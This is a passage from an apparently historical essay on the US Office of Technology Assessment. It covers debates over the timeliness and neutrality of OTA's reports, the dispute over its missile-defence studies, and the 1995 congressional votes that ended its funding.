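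OTA's defenders reply that Congress did not have to wait for the final report. While the main study was still under way, the staff briefed Congress, testified, and wrote technical memoranda and background papers. In fiscal 1991 OTA delivered 44 publications of all kinds and had 46 approved studies in progress. Houghton said that at OTA's busiest, its staff testified to committees more than once a week.

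Earlier work also made later answers quicker, so a committee that asked about a subject OTA had already covered could get help while a bill was still pending. Blair told Statecraft that after OTA had finished a large study for the debate on the Clean Air Act, both sides of the responsible committees could ask its staff how a particular provision would affect a particular state. Likewise, the big study of electric power led to a narrower one on the effects of electromagnetic fields from new transmission lines.

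This reply is partly right, but OTA's working group found that interim products "inevitably delay the final assessment", because they did not fit the usual timetable of panels and reviews. On one assessment, the team had spent as much time analysing bills as writing the report. The aides also seldom mentioned interim products when the group interviewed them about OTA, perhaps because they did not think the products important, or because the interviews were about full assessments.

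Another defence is that other institutions were slow too. Blair, who later worked at the National Academies for twenty years, said the Academies constantly struggled with the same problem, perhaps more than OTA had. He conceded that timeliness had been a real weakness of OTA's and one of the reasons for its closure. His comparison weakens the idea that Congress could have got equally thorough work sooner elsewhere, though it does not help a committee that needed a shorter answer.

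### Late for the problem

Some of the subjects OTA studied mattered beyond a single vote in Congress. It published a report on tanker safety and the prevention of oil spills in 1975 and reissued it in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. A two-year wait mattered little for a report that was still useful fifteen years later. But the reissue also suggests that much of what OTA had advised on in 1975 still needed doing.

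Houghton gave other examples of studies that stayed in use for a long time. He said a single study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. That figure doesn't measure how many bills passed or improved, but it does show that demand for the study lasted well beyond any one deadline. OTA also reprinted the summaries of two popular reports on tropical forests and biological diversity in 1992.

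The working group also found several cases in which Congress passed a law up to about five years after an OTA report and the law had much in common with it. If these cases are sound, Walker's claim that late reports did not help Congress do its job is too sweeping. However, the evidence is only resemblance, and a law may resemble a report because both drew on the same experts. Vary Coates, who had directed studies at OTA, took a more modest view in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* Coates thought that an occasional report clearly affected a decision, but that most worked indirectly, by influencing journalists and constituents who then influenced Congress.

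The people who advised OTA disagreed about whether it should do shorter assessments. The working group proposed experimenting with them. An outside expert at its workshop urged OTA to resist, arguing that every short study took staff away from the one place in the federal government that could "sit and think" about longer-term issues, especially those where hasty action might do irreversible harm. Another participant strongly agreed.

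On balance, the criticism that OTA was too slow holds for votes that were already scheduled when a committee asked for help. It is much weaker for subjects such as climate change, nuclear waste and oil spills, where Congress would be making decisions for decades. Unfortunately for OTA, the chairman who had asked for a study had to wait two years for it, while the benefit often went to members of a later Congress, who had not asked for the report and might not know which office had written it.

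## How did it protect its reputation for neutrality, and did the protection hold?

OTA had practical reasons to stay neutral. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, a 1996 study of the office, Bimber attributed experts' behavior to the structure of the institution they serve. Advisers who serve one person, such as a president, gain by taking sides because that person controls their jobs and wants arguments he can use. An agency that serves many politicians from both parties, as OTA did, is safer giving all of them information and withholding its own positions, since any recommendation will annoy some of them and any of them may later have a say in its budget.

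In this theory, the private beliefs of OTA's staff matter little, because even those with strong opinions could have good reason to keep them out of a report. If the theory is right, OTA should have been more careful when members of both parties had to approve its work than when they did not.

### Options instead of recommendations

In the 1972 House debate, Delbert Latta, a conservative Ohio Republican, objected to a committee report that called OTA's board a "policymaking body". Kunkle recounts that John Davis of Georgia, the Democrat in charge of the bill, quickly agreed and promised that the office would have no policymaking powers over Congress. OTA nevertheless made recommendations in its first assessment. Blair told Statecraft that the office came to see this as probably a mistake and never did it again. It offered policy options instead.

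OTA tried to supply findings and leave judgements to elected members. A recommendation requires both, because an analyst who says that Congress should ban a product has to establish what the product does and then decide that the harm outweighs the drawbacks of a ban.

OTA still reached firm conclusions about facts. In 1983 a committee asked about polygraphs, or lie detectors. OTA's staff reviewed the available research, without doing experiments of their own, and found no scientific support for using the machines to screen personnel. In criminal investigations, they found, polygraphs detected deception better than chance but still made a considerable number of errors. According to Keiper, these findings were a large part of why Congress strictly limited employers' use of the test in 1988.

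OTA could be just as blunt about a government programme. It found that companies would wait many years for a new product to pay for itself but wanted energy-saving investments to do so within three. A 10 per cent tax credit had almost no effect on this. Congress dropped the credit, according to Shuger's admiring profile of the office, *How to Revolutionize Washington with 140 People*.

Some members of Congress wanted OTA to do more than describe options. George Brown, who later chaired its board, thought OTA's habit of presenting every point of view was "both a strength and a weakness". *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, a news agency report (Reppert, 1988), quoted him as saying that OTA should at least have the opportunity to name the best option. Another leading congressman complained to the New York Times that members needed "clear strategic advice". Blair admitted that readers might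 infer a recommendation from how OTA described each option's consequences, though he did not think the staff intended this.

OTA also put people who disagreed with each other on the same advisory panel. For a 1993 study of drug companies' research costs, it brought together economists, activists, company officials, liberals and conservatives. Keiper writes that the report sided with neither the industry nor its critics, though it did find that government laboratories had no means of protecting the public's investment in new drugs. A company official who had criticised the drafts would have struggled to claim afterwards that OTA had ignored the industry.

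Panel members had no veto, however. The project team decided which criticisms to accept, according to Warner's *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984), a critical report for the Heritage Foundation. The team then sent its final draft to OTA's director with a memo listing the reviewers' main objections and OTA's answers. The board received the same memo before voting on release, so its members could find out who had objected and why.

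None of this prevented complaints. Republicans disliked a series of reports on industrial policy, and Democrats disliked others on deregulation. Advocates of unorthodox cancer treatments said the official running a study of these treatments was probably biased, because he had worked at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a leading centre of conventional treatment. Gibbons disputed the charge, but in 1990 protesters came to OTA's offices. Most of these quarrels were small, and complaints from both sides did OTA little harm. The quarrel over missile defence was much larger, and nearly all the complaints came from one side.

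### Could a shield in space work?

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced on television what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. Opponents called it "Star Wars". Reagan hoped to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989) stresses that he meant to protect people, not just missile launchers and other military targets.

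A long-range missile is easiest to find and destroy in its first few minutes of flight, while its engines are burning and before it releases its warheads. To reach a missile over the Soviet Union in that time, a weapon would probably have to be in orbit already. Lasers and particle beams looked promising because they would cross thousands of miles almost instantly. But a laser has to stay on the same spot on the missile long enough to damage it, and satellites in low orbits spend most of their time over the wrong part of the earth, so the United States would need many satellites. The Soviet Union could also attack them or simply build more missiles.

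OTA expected questions from Congress about directed-energy weapons for missile defence in space, so it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study them. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) concluded that a "perfect or near-perfect" defence was so unlikely that neither the public nor the government should count on one. Carter had worked at OTA before and later became Secretary of Defense under President Obama.

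Carter used "perfect or near-perfect" to mean a defence that would leave the Soviet Union unable to do mortal damage to American society. If the Soviet Union launched 5,000 warheads, a shield that stopped 95 per cent would let 250 through, enough to destroy every large American city. A defence of missile silos could let far more through and still be worth having, because its purpose would be to save enough missiles to strike back. His conclusion, as worded, therefore applied to the president's stated aim and not to this more modest one.

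People on both sides overlooked the distinction. John Anderson, a former congressman, cited the paper in the New York Times to support the view that no kind of strategic defence could work. Warner, who thought the paper unfair, summarised it as a verdict on any successful missile defence that used beam weapons.

On 4 June 1984 William Taft, the deputy secretary of defense, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". A study team from the SDI office, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the physicist Robert Jastrow with two colleagues had written critiques. Warner reports that these critics had "detailed exhaustively" the paper's shortcomings but gives no examples.

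Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's critiques to three outside reviewers. They praised Carter's work and advised Gibbons not to withdraw the paper. He reported this to the board in July, and OTA kept the paper in print.

The disagreement was partly about how far anyone could judge a technology before the research was done. Reagan had started SDI to find out whether an effective defence was possible, so a supporter could fairly object that Carter had prejudged the answer after one year. But one argument against SDI did not depend on the state of lasers in 1984. Lakoff and York point out that the United States had responded to Soviet defences in the 1960s partly by putting several warheads on each missile, which gave the defender many more targets to stop. Better lasers would help only if they improved faster than Soviet ways of getting past them.

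York knew the subject well because he had directed the Pentagon's research and engineering under Eisenhower and Kennedy. But he and Lakoff openly criticized SDI and drew heavily on OTA's studies, so their book does not independently support Carter's findings.

### The case against OTA

Warner argued that OTA had chosen an opponent of missile defence to write the paper and then other opponents to defend it. Carter had co-chaired a forum on space defence for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned against SDI. The three reviewers were Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the work behind the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force lieutenant general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defense. Warner called all three unsympathetic to strategic defence but gave evidence only for Townes, who had publicly opposed SDI.

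Two of the three reviewers had made careers in defence, so it is hard to dismiss them as peace campaigners. But Gibbons picked them himself and took their verdicts by telephone. OTA usually had opponents criticise its drafts before publication, and a favourable opinion from one prominent supporter of SDI would have been more convincing than all three verdicts.

The paper had not gone through most of OTA's usual safeguards. It had no advisory panel, and Carter was its only author. Background papers did not need the board's approval, and any member of Congress could ask for one. The director could also spend up to $30,000 without asking the board, and this paper cost $29,700. The board customarily had at least three days to look at such papers, but OTA sent this one to board members on a Monday and Senator Larry Pressler, a South Dakota Republican, released it the next day.

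This fits Bimber's theory well, because OTA took its firmest position on a partisan subject in a paper that the many members of Congress it answered to had not approved. However, Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, had jointly asked OTA to publish the paper, so it was not a Democratic project.

OTA was also partly to blame for how people used Carter's paper. Readers could learn from the preface that a background paper was different from a full assessment, and that OTA used such papers to explore a subject or support a larger study. But the day after the release, Gibbons read large sections aloud to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and appeared to agree with the conclusion. A senator who was listening could reasonably have taken the conclusion for OTA's own view.

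The most telling criticism came from OTA's advisory council, which, unlike the Pentagon, had no missile programme to protect. After publication, the council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with the study and warned him against publishing anything else with similar flaws. One council member thought OTA should have known how controversial the subject was and taken more care.

The charge that OTA had given away secrets is harder to judge. Carter and Peter Sharfman, who ran OTA's international security programme, had very high clearances. In October 1983 Carter spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, where scientists briefed him on Excalibur, an X-ray laser that would draw its power from a nuclear explosion. Sharfman later showed the draft to an Army official, who returned it on 10 April and warned that it contained sensitive material that came under the Department of Energy and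 the SDI office. According to Warner, OTA never asked the SDI office for clearance and apparently did not consult the Department of Energy.

That was careless, but it does not prove that the paper contained secrets. A Livermore scientist complained to Senator Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican and the board's vice chairman, that Carter had revealed unpublished ideas that the people he interviewed had protected or classified. In the same letter, though, the scientist called the material "possibly classified", which is a weaker charge. When Senator James McClure, an Idaho Republican, asked the FBI to investigate, it replied that it needed a request from the board or one of the agencies involved. Orrin Hatch, still a member of OTA's board, then asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate.

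The Pentagon was reluctant to ask for an FBI investigation. Warner says this was because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages in public and admit that its own procedures were lax. His explanation is plausible, but the Pentagon's reluctance left him without proof when he published his report in November 1984. By then, OTA and the Pentagon were drafting a standard clearance procedure for future reports.

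### Who should sit on the panel?

At a meeting in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out, OTA's board ordered a full assessment of missile defence. Stevens warned at the meeting that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by going into such partisan subjects.

Warner thought the new study was already unbalanced. Its manager, Thomas Karas, had recently written a book concluding that space lasers would not protect the country. Carter was on the advisory panel, where Warner counted about four opponents of SDI for every sympathiser. Warner had a similar complaint about an OTA workshop on arms control in space that January. Its chairman, McGeorge Bundy, had called Reagan's speech "one of the most irresponsible and destructive utterances" by a president in the nuclear age, and Warner found only one clear supporter of strategic defence among the participants.

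These are Warner's own classifications, but Bundy was certainly a poor choice if OTA wanted to look neutral. The right balance for the panel is less obvious. On a question such as who should pay for drug research, equal numbers from each side make sense because the sides want different things. On whether a laser can destroy a missile, an even split could misrepresent expert opinion if most experts agree. Neither OTA nor Warner had an agreed way to tell whether a panel was lopsided because of how its members were chosen or because the evidence favored one side.

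Some of his proposed reforms would have been cheap and useful. He wanted OTA to print dissents from panel members and, as GAO already did, to print an agency's comments at the back of any report that relied on that agency's information. Readers could then have compared Carter's paper with the Pentagon's objections. He also wanted to let members of Congress nominate some panelists and reviewers, and to let panels veto reports they thought biased. The nominations would have brought politicians' nominees back into OTA's work only six years after Peterson had removed them from its staff, and a veto might have stopped any report on a subject like SDI.

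### The 1988 report

OTA published its first full report on missile defence in 1985. Keiper describes it as more thorough, more balanced and more equivocal than Carter's paper, but it still offered supporters of SDI little hope. A third study followed after two more years of research. The complete, classified version had about 900 pages.

In an April 1988 editorial, *Catastrophic Failure*, the Los Angeles Times complained that the Pentagon had kept the third report out of circulation for nearly a year after receiving it for security clearance. When a summary appeared in the Washington Post, the Pentagon replied that some of the most damaging criticisms relied on old information. If they did, the Pentagon's own delay was partly responsible. OTA had got into trouble in 1984 for skipping formal clearance. This time it sought clearance, which gave the department it was criticising a way to delay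 the report.

The main findings, which Shuger quotes, were less absolute than Carter's. Even on generous assumptions, the system might stop only a few, or at best "a modest fraction", of the Soviet warheads in an attack. It might protect a useful share of certain military targets. Soviet anti-satellite weapons could threaten it and perhaps prevent its full deployment.

OTA's most serious doubt was about software. Computers would have to track the missiles, assign weapons to them and control the whole battle within minutes, and nobody could test this against a real Soviet attack. OTA therefore saw a significant probability that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a war. It did not expect software engineering to improve enough in the foreseeable future to reduce that risk much.

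Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, attacked OTA in the Senate on 26 April. He said it had been "obsessed" since 1983 with proving SDI wrongheaded and dangerous, and had long ago lost any pretence of being an objective scientific group. He considered most of its reports useless or irrelevant, but called its work on SDI "both pernicious and distorted", according to the Congressional Research Service.

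Helms's description does not fit the 1988 report very well. Analysts obsessed with discrediting SDI would hardly have conceded that it might protect some military targets. That January, Sharfman had also claimed that Carter's main findings had become conventional wisdom and that even the SDI office would now agree with them. He had a stake in saying so, but the following year Lakoff and York gave the claim some support. They found that the project had so far shown only that a comprehensive defence was not possible in the foreseeable future.

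Blair, who worked at OTA throughout the dispute, told Statecraft that the reports were not partisan. He said that Carter had asked whether SDI would work, and that the evidence at the time was pretty clear that the system Reagan first proposed would not. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, said much the same in 2016. Neither is a neutral witness, since Blair was an OTA manager and Holt spent years trying to revive the office.

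OTA's main protection was to list options without recommending one. This keeps an agency out of disputes about what Congress ought to do, but it cannot help much when the dispute is about whether something works and one party has already promised that it will. OTA's 1988 report on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) recommended nothing, yet it still gave Democrats an argument for cutting the programme. The Los Angeles Times cited the report in calling for the SDI budget to fall from nearly $4 billion a year to $2 billion or less.

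### How the two parties saw the office

Even OTA's critics saw some value in it. Warner wrote that its quality controls as a whole seemed "as careful and complete" as those of GAO and CBO, and that Congress needed analysis independent of industry, lobbies and the executive. He complained mainly about papers that escaped those controls. Stevens told Reppert in 1988 that OTA had wasted time becoming a focal point for dissidents on SDI and sometimes strayed into social policy, but did a good job when it kept to technology. Gibbons said OTA had by then gained a lot of support from conservatives and business because they saw it as "technology neutral".

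The best evidence in OTA's favour comes from 1991, when a joint project of the centrist-to-liberal Brookings Institution and the conservative American Enterprise Institute found that OTA was "considered highly credible by members of both parties", according to Cato Unbound. The project attributed this largely to OTA's efforts to avoid firm stands on policy. The finding came three years after Helms's speech, so the missile defence dispute had evidently not ruined OTA's reputation in Congress as a whole.

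Keiper reported in 2005 that many leading Republicans and their aides had believed OTA was too liberal, though they rarely admitted it in public. They thought it used its reputation for neutrality to undermine conservative ideas and give liberal ones what he called "a supposedly scientific rationale". Many were still bitter about missile defence, and a few remembered the accusations against Kennedy in the 1970s. Newt Gingrich, the Georgia Republican who became Speaker of the House in 1995, called OTA a staff-driven bureaucracy "made up largely of liberal Democrats".

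Both accounts could be true. If Republicans mostly kept their suspicions private, a study in 1991 might have missed them. Many Republicans also joined Congress after 1991 and had never worked with OTA. But people who are asked years later why they closed an agency may remember a stronger objection than they felt at the time.

Jon Peha, the Carnegie Mellon professor, thought it unsurprising that Republicans worried about bias, since Democrats had dominated Congress for the whole of OTA's life. But he warned that even the appearance of bias could be devastating to such an organisation. OTA's board was split evenly between the parties to prevent that appearance, but most Republicans in Congress never sat on it.

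Keiper thought that certain ideological biases were common among OTA's staff. That is quite possible, but it doesn't show that their reports were biased. By Bimber's reasoning, liberal analysts who depended on Republican votes had a strong motive to be careful. A fair test would compare OTA's findings with later evidence across many subjects and ask whether its mistakes tended to favour one party. Neither its critics nor its defenders attempted this. On the available evidence, OTA was credible to most of the members who dealt with it, but it never recovered the trust of some Republicans who cared about missile defence.

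### Whose values?

In *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), Richard Sclove accepted that OTA's review process kept its studies non-partisan, but he argued that OTA helped create a false impression that policy analysis can be objective. Before analysts can study a technology, they have to decide which effects are worth looking at and what to count as a benefit or a harm, and evidence alone cannot settle either question.

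OTA's reports usually dealt with matters such as efficiency, jobs, economic growth, health, the environment and national security. Few people in Washington would object to these concerns, which is why, according to Sclove, OTA's staff did not notice that they were values. He thought it impossible to do without values, and wanted the staff to say which ones they were using and to consider others, such as whether a technology would strengthen or weaken local democracy.

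OTA's own work depended on value judgments. Its climate team sensibly gave priority to damage that might be very expensive or impossible to reverse, but someone who cared most about the poorest communities might have started elsewhere. In the missile defence dispute, much of the answer depended on the standard used. SDI looked hopeless for protecting every city and somewhat better for protecting certain military targets. Carter took his standard from the president, which was fair, but no calculation could have shown that it was the right one.

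Sclove also thought that OTA's panels were less diverse in outlook than they appeared. Experts who disagree about a technology still tend to be well educated, well paid and keen on more research funding. OTA added representatives of industry, labour unions and environmental groups, but he argued that organised groups also leave things out.

He asked readers to imagine an OTA study of cars, home air conditioning and suburban streets without pavements, all of which he thought had made American neighbourhoods less sociable. The consumer group's representative would ask about price and safety, the union's about wages, and the environmentalist about pollution. Probably nobody would ask whether neighbours would stop talking to each other, because no organisation represents that interest.

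Sclove's remedy was to add panels of ordinary citizens, as the Danish Board of Technology had done since the 1980s. In Denmark about fifteen lay people read about a subject over two weekends, question experts in public and write their own report. Experts would still do the technical analysis, and the citizens would say what they thought mattered.

Former members of OTA's staff rejected part of this criticism. One called the charge that it had left citizens out "outrageous" and said the process was "nothing if not participatory". Fred Wood, another former staff member, called public participation a bedrock principle of OTA's work, though he mainly meant participation by organised groups. He conceded that it took time, could fall short of a full balance and left some people unsatisfied. These replies show that OTA listened to a great many outsiders, but they do not address Sclove's point about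 people who belong to no organised group.

OTA sometimes took an interest in ordinary experience. Keiper describes a report on Alzheimer's disease with two pages on a month in one family's life. The family had to learn the medical terms, find out what government insurance would cover and deal with agencies that kept sending them elsewhere. However, OTA's staff chose which details of that month to include, and the family had no say in the study's questions.

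The objection about values is harder to answer. Blair came closest when he told Statecraft that OTA had made it a high priority to stay out of the values part of a debate. That describes well how OTA handled recommendations, but Sclove argues that values had already entered a study when a committee and OTA's staff settled its scope, long before anyone wrote an option.

Sclove's remedy also relies on the organisers' judgements about what matters, because they have to choose the citizens, the background reading and the experts the citizens question. The Danish panels consisted of volunteers who had answered an advertisement or an invitation, not a random sample of the population. Sclove had also spent years promoting such panels in the United States, so he was not a detached judge of them.

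Openness about values might also have been dangerous for OTA. If OTA had stated in a report that it was judging a technology by its effect on local democracy, or on the least advantaged, it would have been more honest about its assumptions, but some of the members of Congress who controlled its budget would have seen that it had started from values they did not share.

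## How did Congress abolish the office in 1995?

In November 1994 Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress, taking the House for the first time in forty years. They wanted to balance the federal budget, and their leaders decided to start by cutting Congress's own spending. The annual legislative branch appropriations bill funds members' offices, committee staff, the Library of Congress, the Capitol Police and the support agencies, which then included OTA, with a budget of about $22 million.

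Ron Packard, a California Republican, managed the bill when the House took it up on 21 June 1995. He called the occasion important "in a symbolic sense", since the bill covered only about a tenth of one per cent of federal spending (Congressional Record, 1995). Packard wanted to show that Congress would cut its own spending before anyone else's. He said that cutting the rest of the government in the same proportion would reduce the deficit by $133 billion in a year.

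Packard's bill reduced spending by $155 million, or 8.2 per cent, and cut about 2,350 jobs. OTA would get nothing. The General Accounting Office would lose 15 per cent of its budget, with further cuts to follow, while funding for the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office would stay level. Packard's subcommittee also stopped paying for the office that flew flags over the Capitol for constituents to buy, and for new members' free sets of the U.S. Code. The only increase was $1.5 million for the Library of Congress, which was digitizing its collections.

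Shortly before the House took up OTA, it voted 215 to 213 against cutting $4.6 million from members' own allowances for staff, equipment and mail. Bob Livingston of Louisiana, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, asked how much members had to "bleed on the floor" to prove they were reforming. The bill was $26 million below the ceiling his committee had set for it, so the House could have kept OTA without exceeding it.

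The House also seems to have let its half of OTA's board lapse, as Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, apparently made no appointments for the new Congress. In the June debate, though, George Brown called Houghton the finest chairman the board had had in his experience, and Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, described himself as a member. These may have been courtesy titles for men whose terms had run out. But the chair was due to pass from the Senate to the House in 1995 under the usual rotation, so Houghton had probably taken it up that year, at least informally. A half-empty board would have weakened OTA but could not have closed it while Congress kept funding it.

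### Houghton's compromise

Vic Fazio of California, the senior Democrat on Packard's subcommittee, offered an amendment giving OTA $18.62 million to continue under the 1972 Act. He pointed out that moving the office from rented space into a federal building would alone save $2 million a year. Houghton then proposed a substitute that would provide $15 million, about a third less than OTA was getting, and move the work into CRS, within the Library of Congress. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican who backed him, said this would cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs. Fazio also supported the substitute, saying it would let Congress "abolish the agency yet retain its mission and the core of its personnel".

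Houghton's text did not mention OTA. It only raised the line for CRS from $60.083 million to $75.083 million and lowered a line for the rest of the Library from $211.664 million to $195.076 million. Everyone in the debate understood that the extra $15 million was for OTA's work, but no independent office would have remained to do it. The House never voted separately on Fazio's original proposal to keep an independent office.

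The $16.6 million cut to the Library gave opponents their best argument. Fazio explained that Houghton had to take money from another agency to avoid raising the bill's total, and that the Library was the only agency getting an increase. He expected House and Senate negotiators to restore the money later from the unused $26 million. As written, though, the amendment would take far more from the Library than its increase.

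James Billington, the Librarian of Congress, had telephoned Packard twice in 24 hours to urge a no vote. Packard told the House that the Library would lose 306 staff and a quarter of its cataloguing, and that 40,000 to 50,000 items would go without preservation. He presented the vote as a choice between shrinking the Library and shrinking OTA. This worked because hardly anyone in Congress wanted to hurt the Library, but it was not quite fair. Packard was describing what would happen if the negotiators did nothing to help, and as subcommittee chairman he would be one of them. Houghton replied that he had also spoken to Billington and thought the Librarian had understood.

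Several senior Republicans defended OTA. Curt Weldon of Pennsylvania chaired a subcommittee on military research that had just added $800 million to the missile defence budget. He said much of the argument for the increase had come from OTA's studies, including its work on the spread of missiles. Jesse Helms had attacked OTA over SDI seven years earlier, but Weldon, who supported missile defence, praised its work. Oxley was waiting for OTA's final figures on what a new wiretapping law would cost telephone companies, because the industry and the FBI had given him very different estimates. Packard answered that CRS, GAO or outside scientists could do the same work.

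### Two votes and a repeat

The House voted twice on OTA that afternoon. Members first voted 228 to 201 to replace Fazio's version with Houghton's, then voted on whether to put the result into the bill. A member who wanted no OTA at all could still prefer the cheaper version in the first vote, and Charles Taylor of North Carolina seems to have done so. He sat on Packard's subcommittee and listed OTA's elimination among the bill's achievements, but he voted for Houghton's substitute and then against the amended proposal. The 228 votes therefore overstate the support for OTA.

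The amended proposal failed by 213 votes to 214. David Bonior, the Democratic whip, protested that the presiding officer, John Linder of Georgia, had closed the vote while two Democrats, Thomas Foglietta of Pennsylvania and Earl Hilliard of Alabama, were standing at the front of the chamber with their voting cards out. Their two votes would have been enough to pass the proposal.

Democrats were already angry about the vote on Houghton's substitute. The House Science Committee had held a vote at the same time several blocks away, and some of its members had to choose between the two. Robert Walker, the Republican who later complained that OTA's reports came too late, chaired the committee. Linder had kept the floor vote open for the committee's members, then warned that he would limit later votes to 17 minutes. Lloyd Doggett, a Texas Democrat on the committee, objected the next day that Linder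 had been lenient with one vote and strict with the other, according to the Congressional Record (1995) for 22 June. He and others said that Republicans had been in a hurry to leave for a fund-raising event in New York. Republicans denied it, and one of them read out the price of a weekend retreat for Democratic donors.

*Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, quoted Richard Gephardt, the Democratic leader, as saying that in nineteen years he had not seen such depth of feeling in the House. The bulletin followed the dispute closely because many of the institute's readers wanted OTA to survive.

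Dick Armey of Texas, the Republican majority leader, watched a videotape of the vote. In the Congressional Record (1995) for the morning of 22 June, he reported that Linder had begun to close the vote, waited for one late Democrat, and closed it after 17 minutes and 10 seconds, when nobody was left at the front of the chamber. Foglietta and Hilliard arrived after that, and a Republican who meant to vote no arrived seconds later. If all three had voted, the amendment would have failed on a tie.

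The list of absentees supports this part of Armey's account. The only Republican on it was Robert Ehrlich of Maryland, who voted no the next day. But the tape could not show whether Linder should have waited a little longer, as he had for the Science Committee an hour earlier.

Armey said that Linder had followed the rules, but he asked the House to vote again. He said members in his own party who had supported Houghton felt "their victory had been snatched from them", and that a perception of unfairness was hard to undo whatever the facts.

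Just before the new vote, Packard asked Republicans to "support the Speaker", who he said was strongly against the amendment. The House passed it by 220 votes to 204. The Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) includes both his appeal and the result.

Foglietta and Hilliard account for little of that margin. Twelve members switched from no on 21 June to yes on 22 June, and only four switched the other way. Seven of the twelve were Republicans, including three from Houghton's state of New York. Some may have decided that OTA's work was worth keeping, while others may have been making amends for how the earlier vote had ended. In total, about thirty Republicans joined nearly all the Democrats in voting yes.

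### The Senate says no

The House bill now contained money for OTA's work, but opponents had another chance to eliminate the office. According to AIP, Senate Republicans had endorsed OTA's elimination as a group, and Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on the legislative branch, intended to carry it out. Packard promised to fight to shut the office down when the two chambers negotiated. Sternberg reported in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress* that OTA's director, Roger Herdman, had been on his way to lobby Senator Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, as the House neared its decision. Herdman had not expected to win in the House, and he warned that the Senate could still undo the result.

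The Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill without OTA on 18 July. Two days later Ernest Hollings of South Carolina offered an amendment on the Senate floor to save its functions. According to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995), Hollings asked for $15 million, the same sum as Houghton, but he also wanted the Librarian of Congress to plan for OTA, GAO and the Government Printing Office to merge by 2002 into an Office of Congressional Services inside the Library. Hollings may have hoped to attract senators who wanted fewer agencies, but senators who only wanted to keep OTA's analysts also had to accept a plan for reorganising two much larger bodies.

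Hollings's co-sponsors included Kennedy, Ted Stevens and Orrin Hatch, although Stevens and Hatch had both objected to OTA's work on missile defence in 1984.

The Senate rejected the amendment by 54 votes to 45. The social science association COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) records that senators tabled the amendment, which disposed of it without a direct vote on its contents. Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, voted with the majority. But three of the five members of Mack's subcommittee had sided with Hollings, including the Vermont Republican James Jeffords. AIP expected most or all of the five to join the negotiations with the House, and would not predict the outcome.

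### What the conference removed

When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, a conference committee with members from both chambers writes a single text, which each chamber must then accept or reject as a whole. Conferees traditionally look for a middle ground. The House had voted $15 million for the office, and the Senate had voted nothing.

AIP's *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995) reported that the conferees agreed on 27 July to end OTA's funding. According to COSSA, they agreed with Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, that OTA was "a luxury" Congress could no longer afford. Reid's role suggests the decision was not purely Republican, although Republicans had a majority in both chambers and had written both bills.

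When the House took up the conference report on 6 September, Packard explained that the conferees had taken $14.999 million from CRS and restored $17.753 million to the Library (Congressional Record, 1995). The second figure is exactly what the House had voted to take from the Library through Houghton's amendment, plus $1.165 million it had voted to take through another amendment to give CBO more money.

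The House passed Houghton's proposed transfer on 22 June, but the conference committee removed it. The Congressional Research Service wrote in its 2020 history of OTA that the transfer "was not passed", which is a mistake, or at best a loose way of saying that it never became law.

The conferees also added $3.615 million for an orderly shutdown, with provisions for severance pay and the disposal of OTA's property. Fazio had complained in June that the original House bill contained no money even for closing the office. Packard also mentioned $6.115 million, but that apparently included $2.5 million for the separate Office of Compliance.

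The House debated the conference report for twenty minutes. James Moran, a Virginia Democrat, warned that without OTA members would rely more on highly paid lobbyists. Fazio said he was voting no because of the loss of OTA and the depth of the cuts to GAO. The House approved the report by 305 votes to 101. Houghton, Hyde, Oxley and Weldon, who had all spoken for OTA in June, voted in favour.

### Closure, veto and final law

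OTA closed on 29 September 1995, the last working day of the fiscal year. Houghton told the House that the staff had kept working to the end, and that committees would receive more than thirty further reports after the office closed. A CD-ROM of all OTA's reports was to follow in January.

The bill was still not law. President Clinton had threatened to veto it if Congress sent it to him before settling the rest of the budget. David Obey of Wisconsin, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, had therefore proposed on 6 September that the House hold it back. He thought it unseemly for Congress to rush through funding for its own agencies while other parts of the government faced a shutdown. Packard replied that passing bills was the best way to avoid a shutdown, and the House rejected Obey's motion by 243 votes to 164.

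Clinton vetoed the bill on 3 October, although AIP had predicted in July that he would probably not confront Congress over how it ran its own business. He objected to the bill's timing, not to OTA's closure. Congress then passed an identical bill under a new number, and Clinton signed it on 19 November, seven weeks after OTA had shut. The new law provided the $3.6 million for closing the office and left the 1972 Act in place.

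### Why a House majority was not enough

Packard's subcommittee had left OTA out of the bill, which gave OTA's opponents an advantage because its supporters had to find a majority to restore it, first on the House floor and then in the Senate. They succeeded in the House and failed in the Senate. The conferees could then choose between the two results, and several had already said what they wanted.

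By September, House members who still wanted to keep OTA's work could do so only by voting down the entire conference report, which contained $2.18 billion for running Congress, including their own staff's pay. Few members would reject it over $15 million, and Houghton himself did not. The 305 votes for the report are therefore weak evidence of how many members wanted OTA to close.

The 220 votes in June are better evidence, although they were for a smaller operation inside CRS and not for the independent office. OTA's opponents would have needed a majority of the House to repeal the 1972 Act in a separate bill. They got 204 votes on 22 June, with the Speaker's support.

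## Why was this agency closed when its sister agencies survived?

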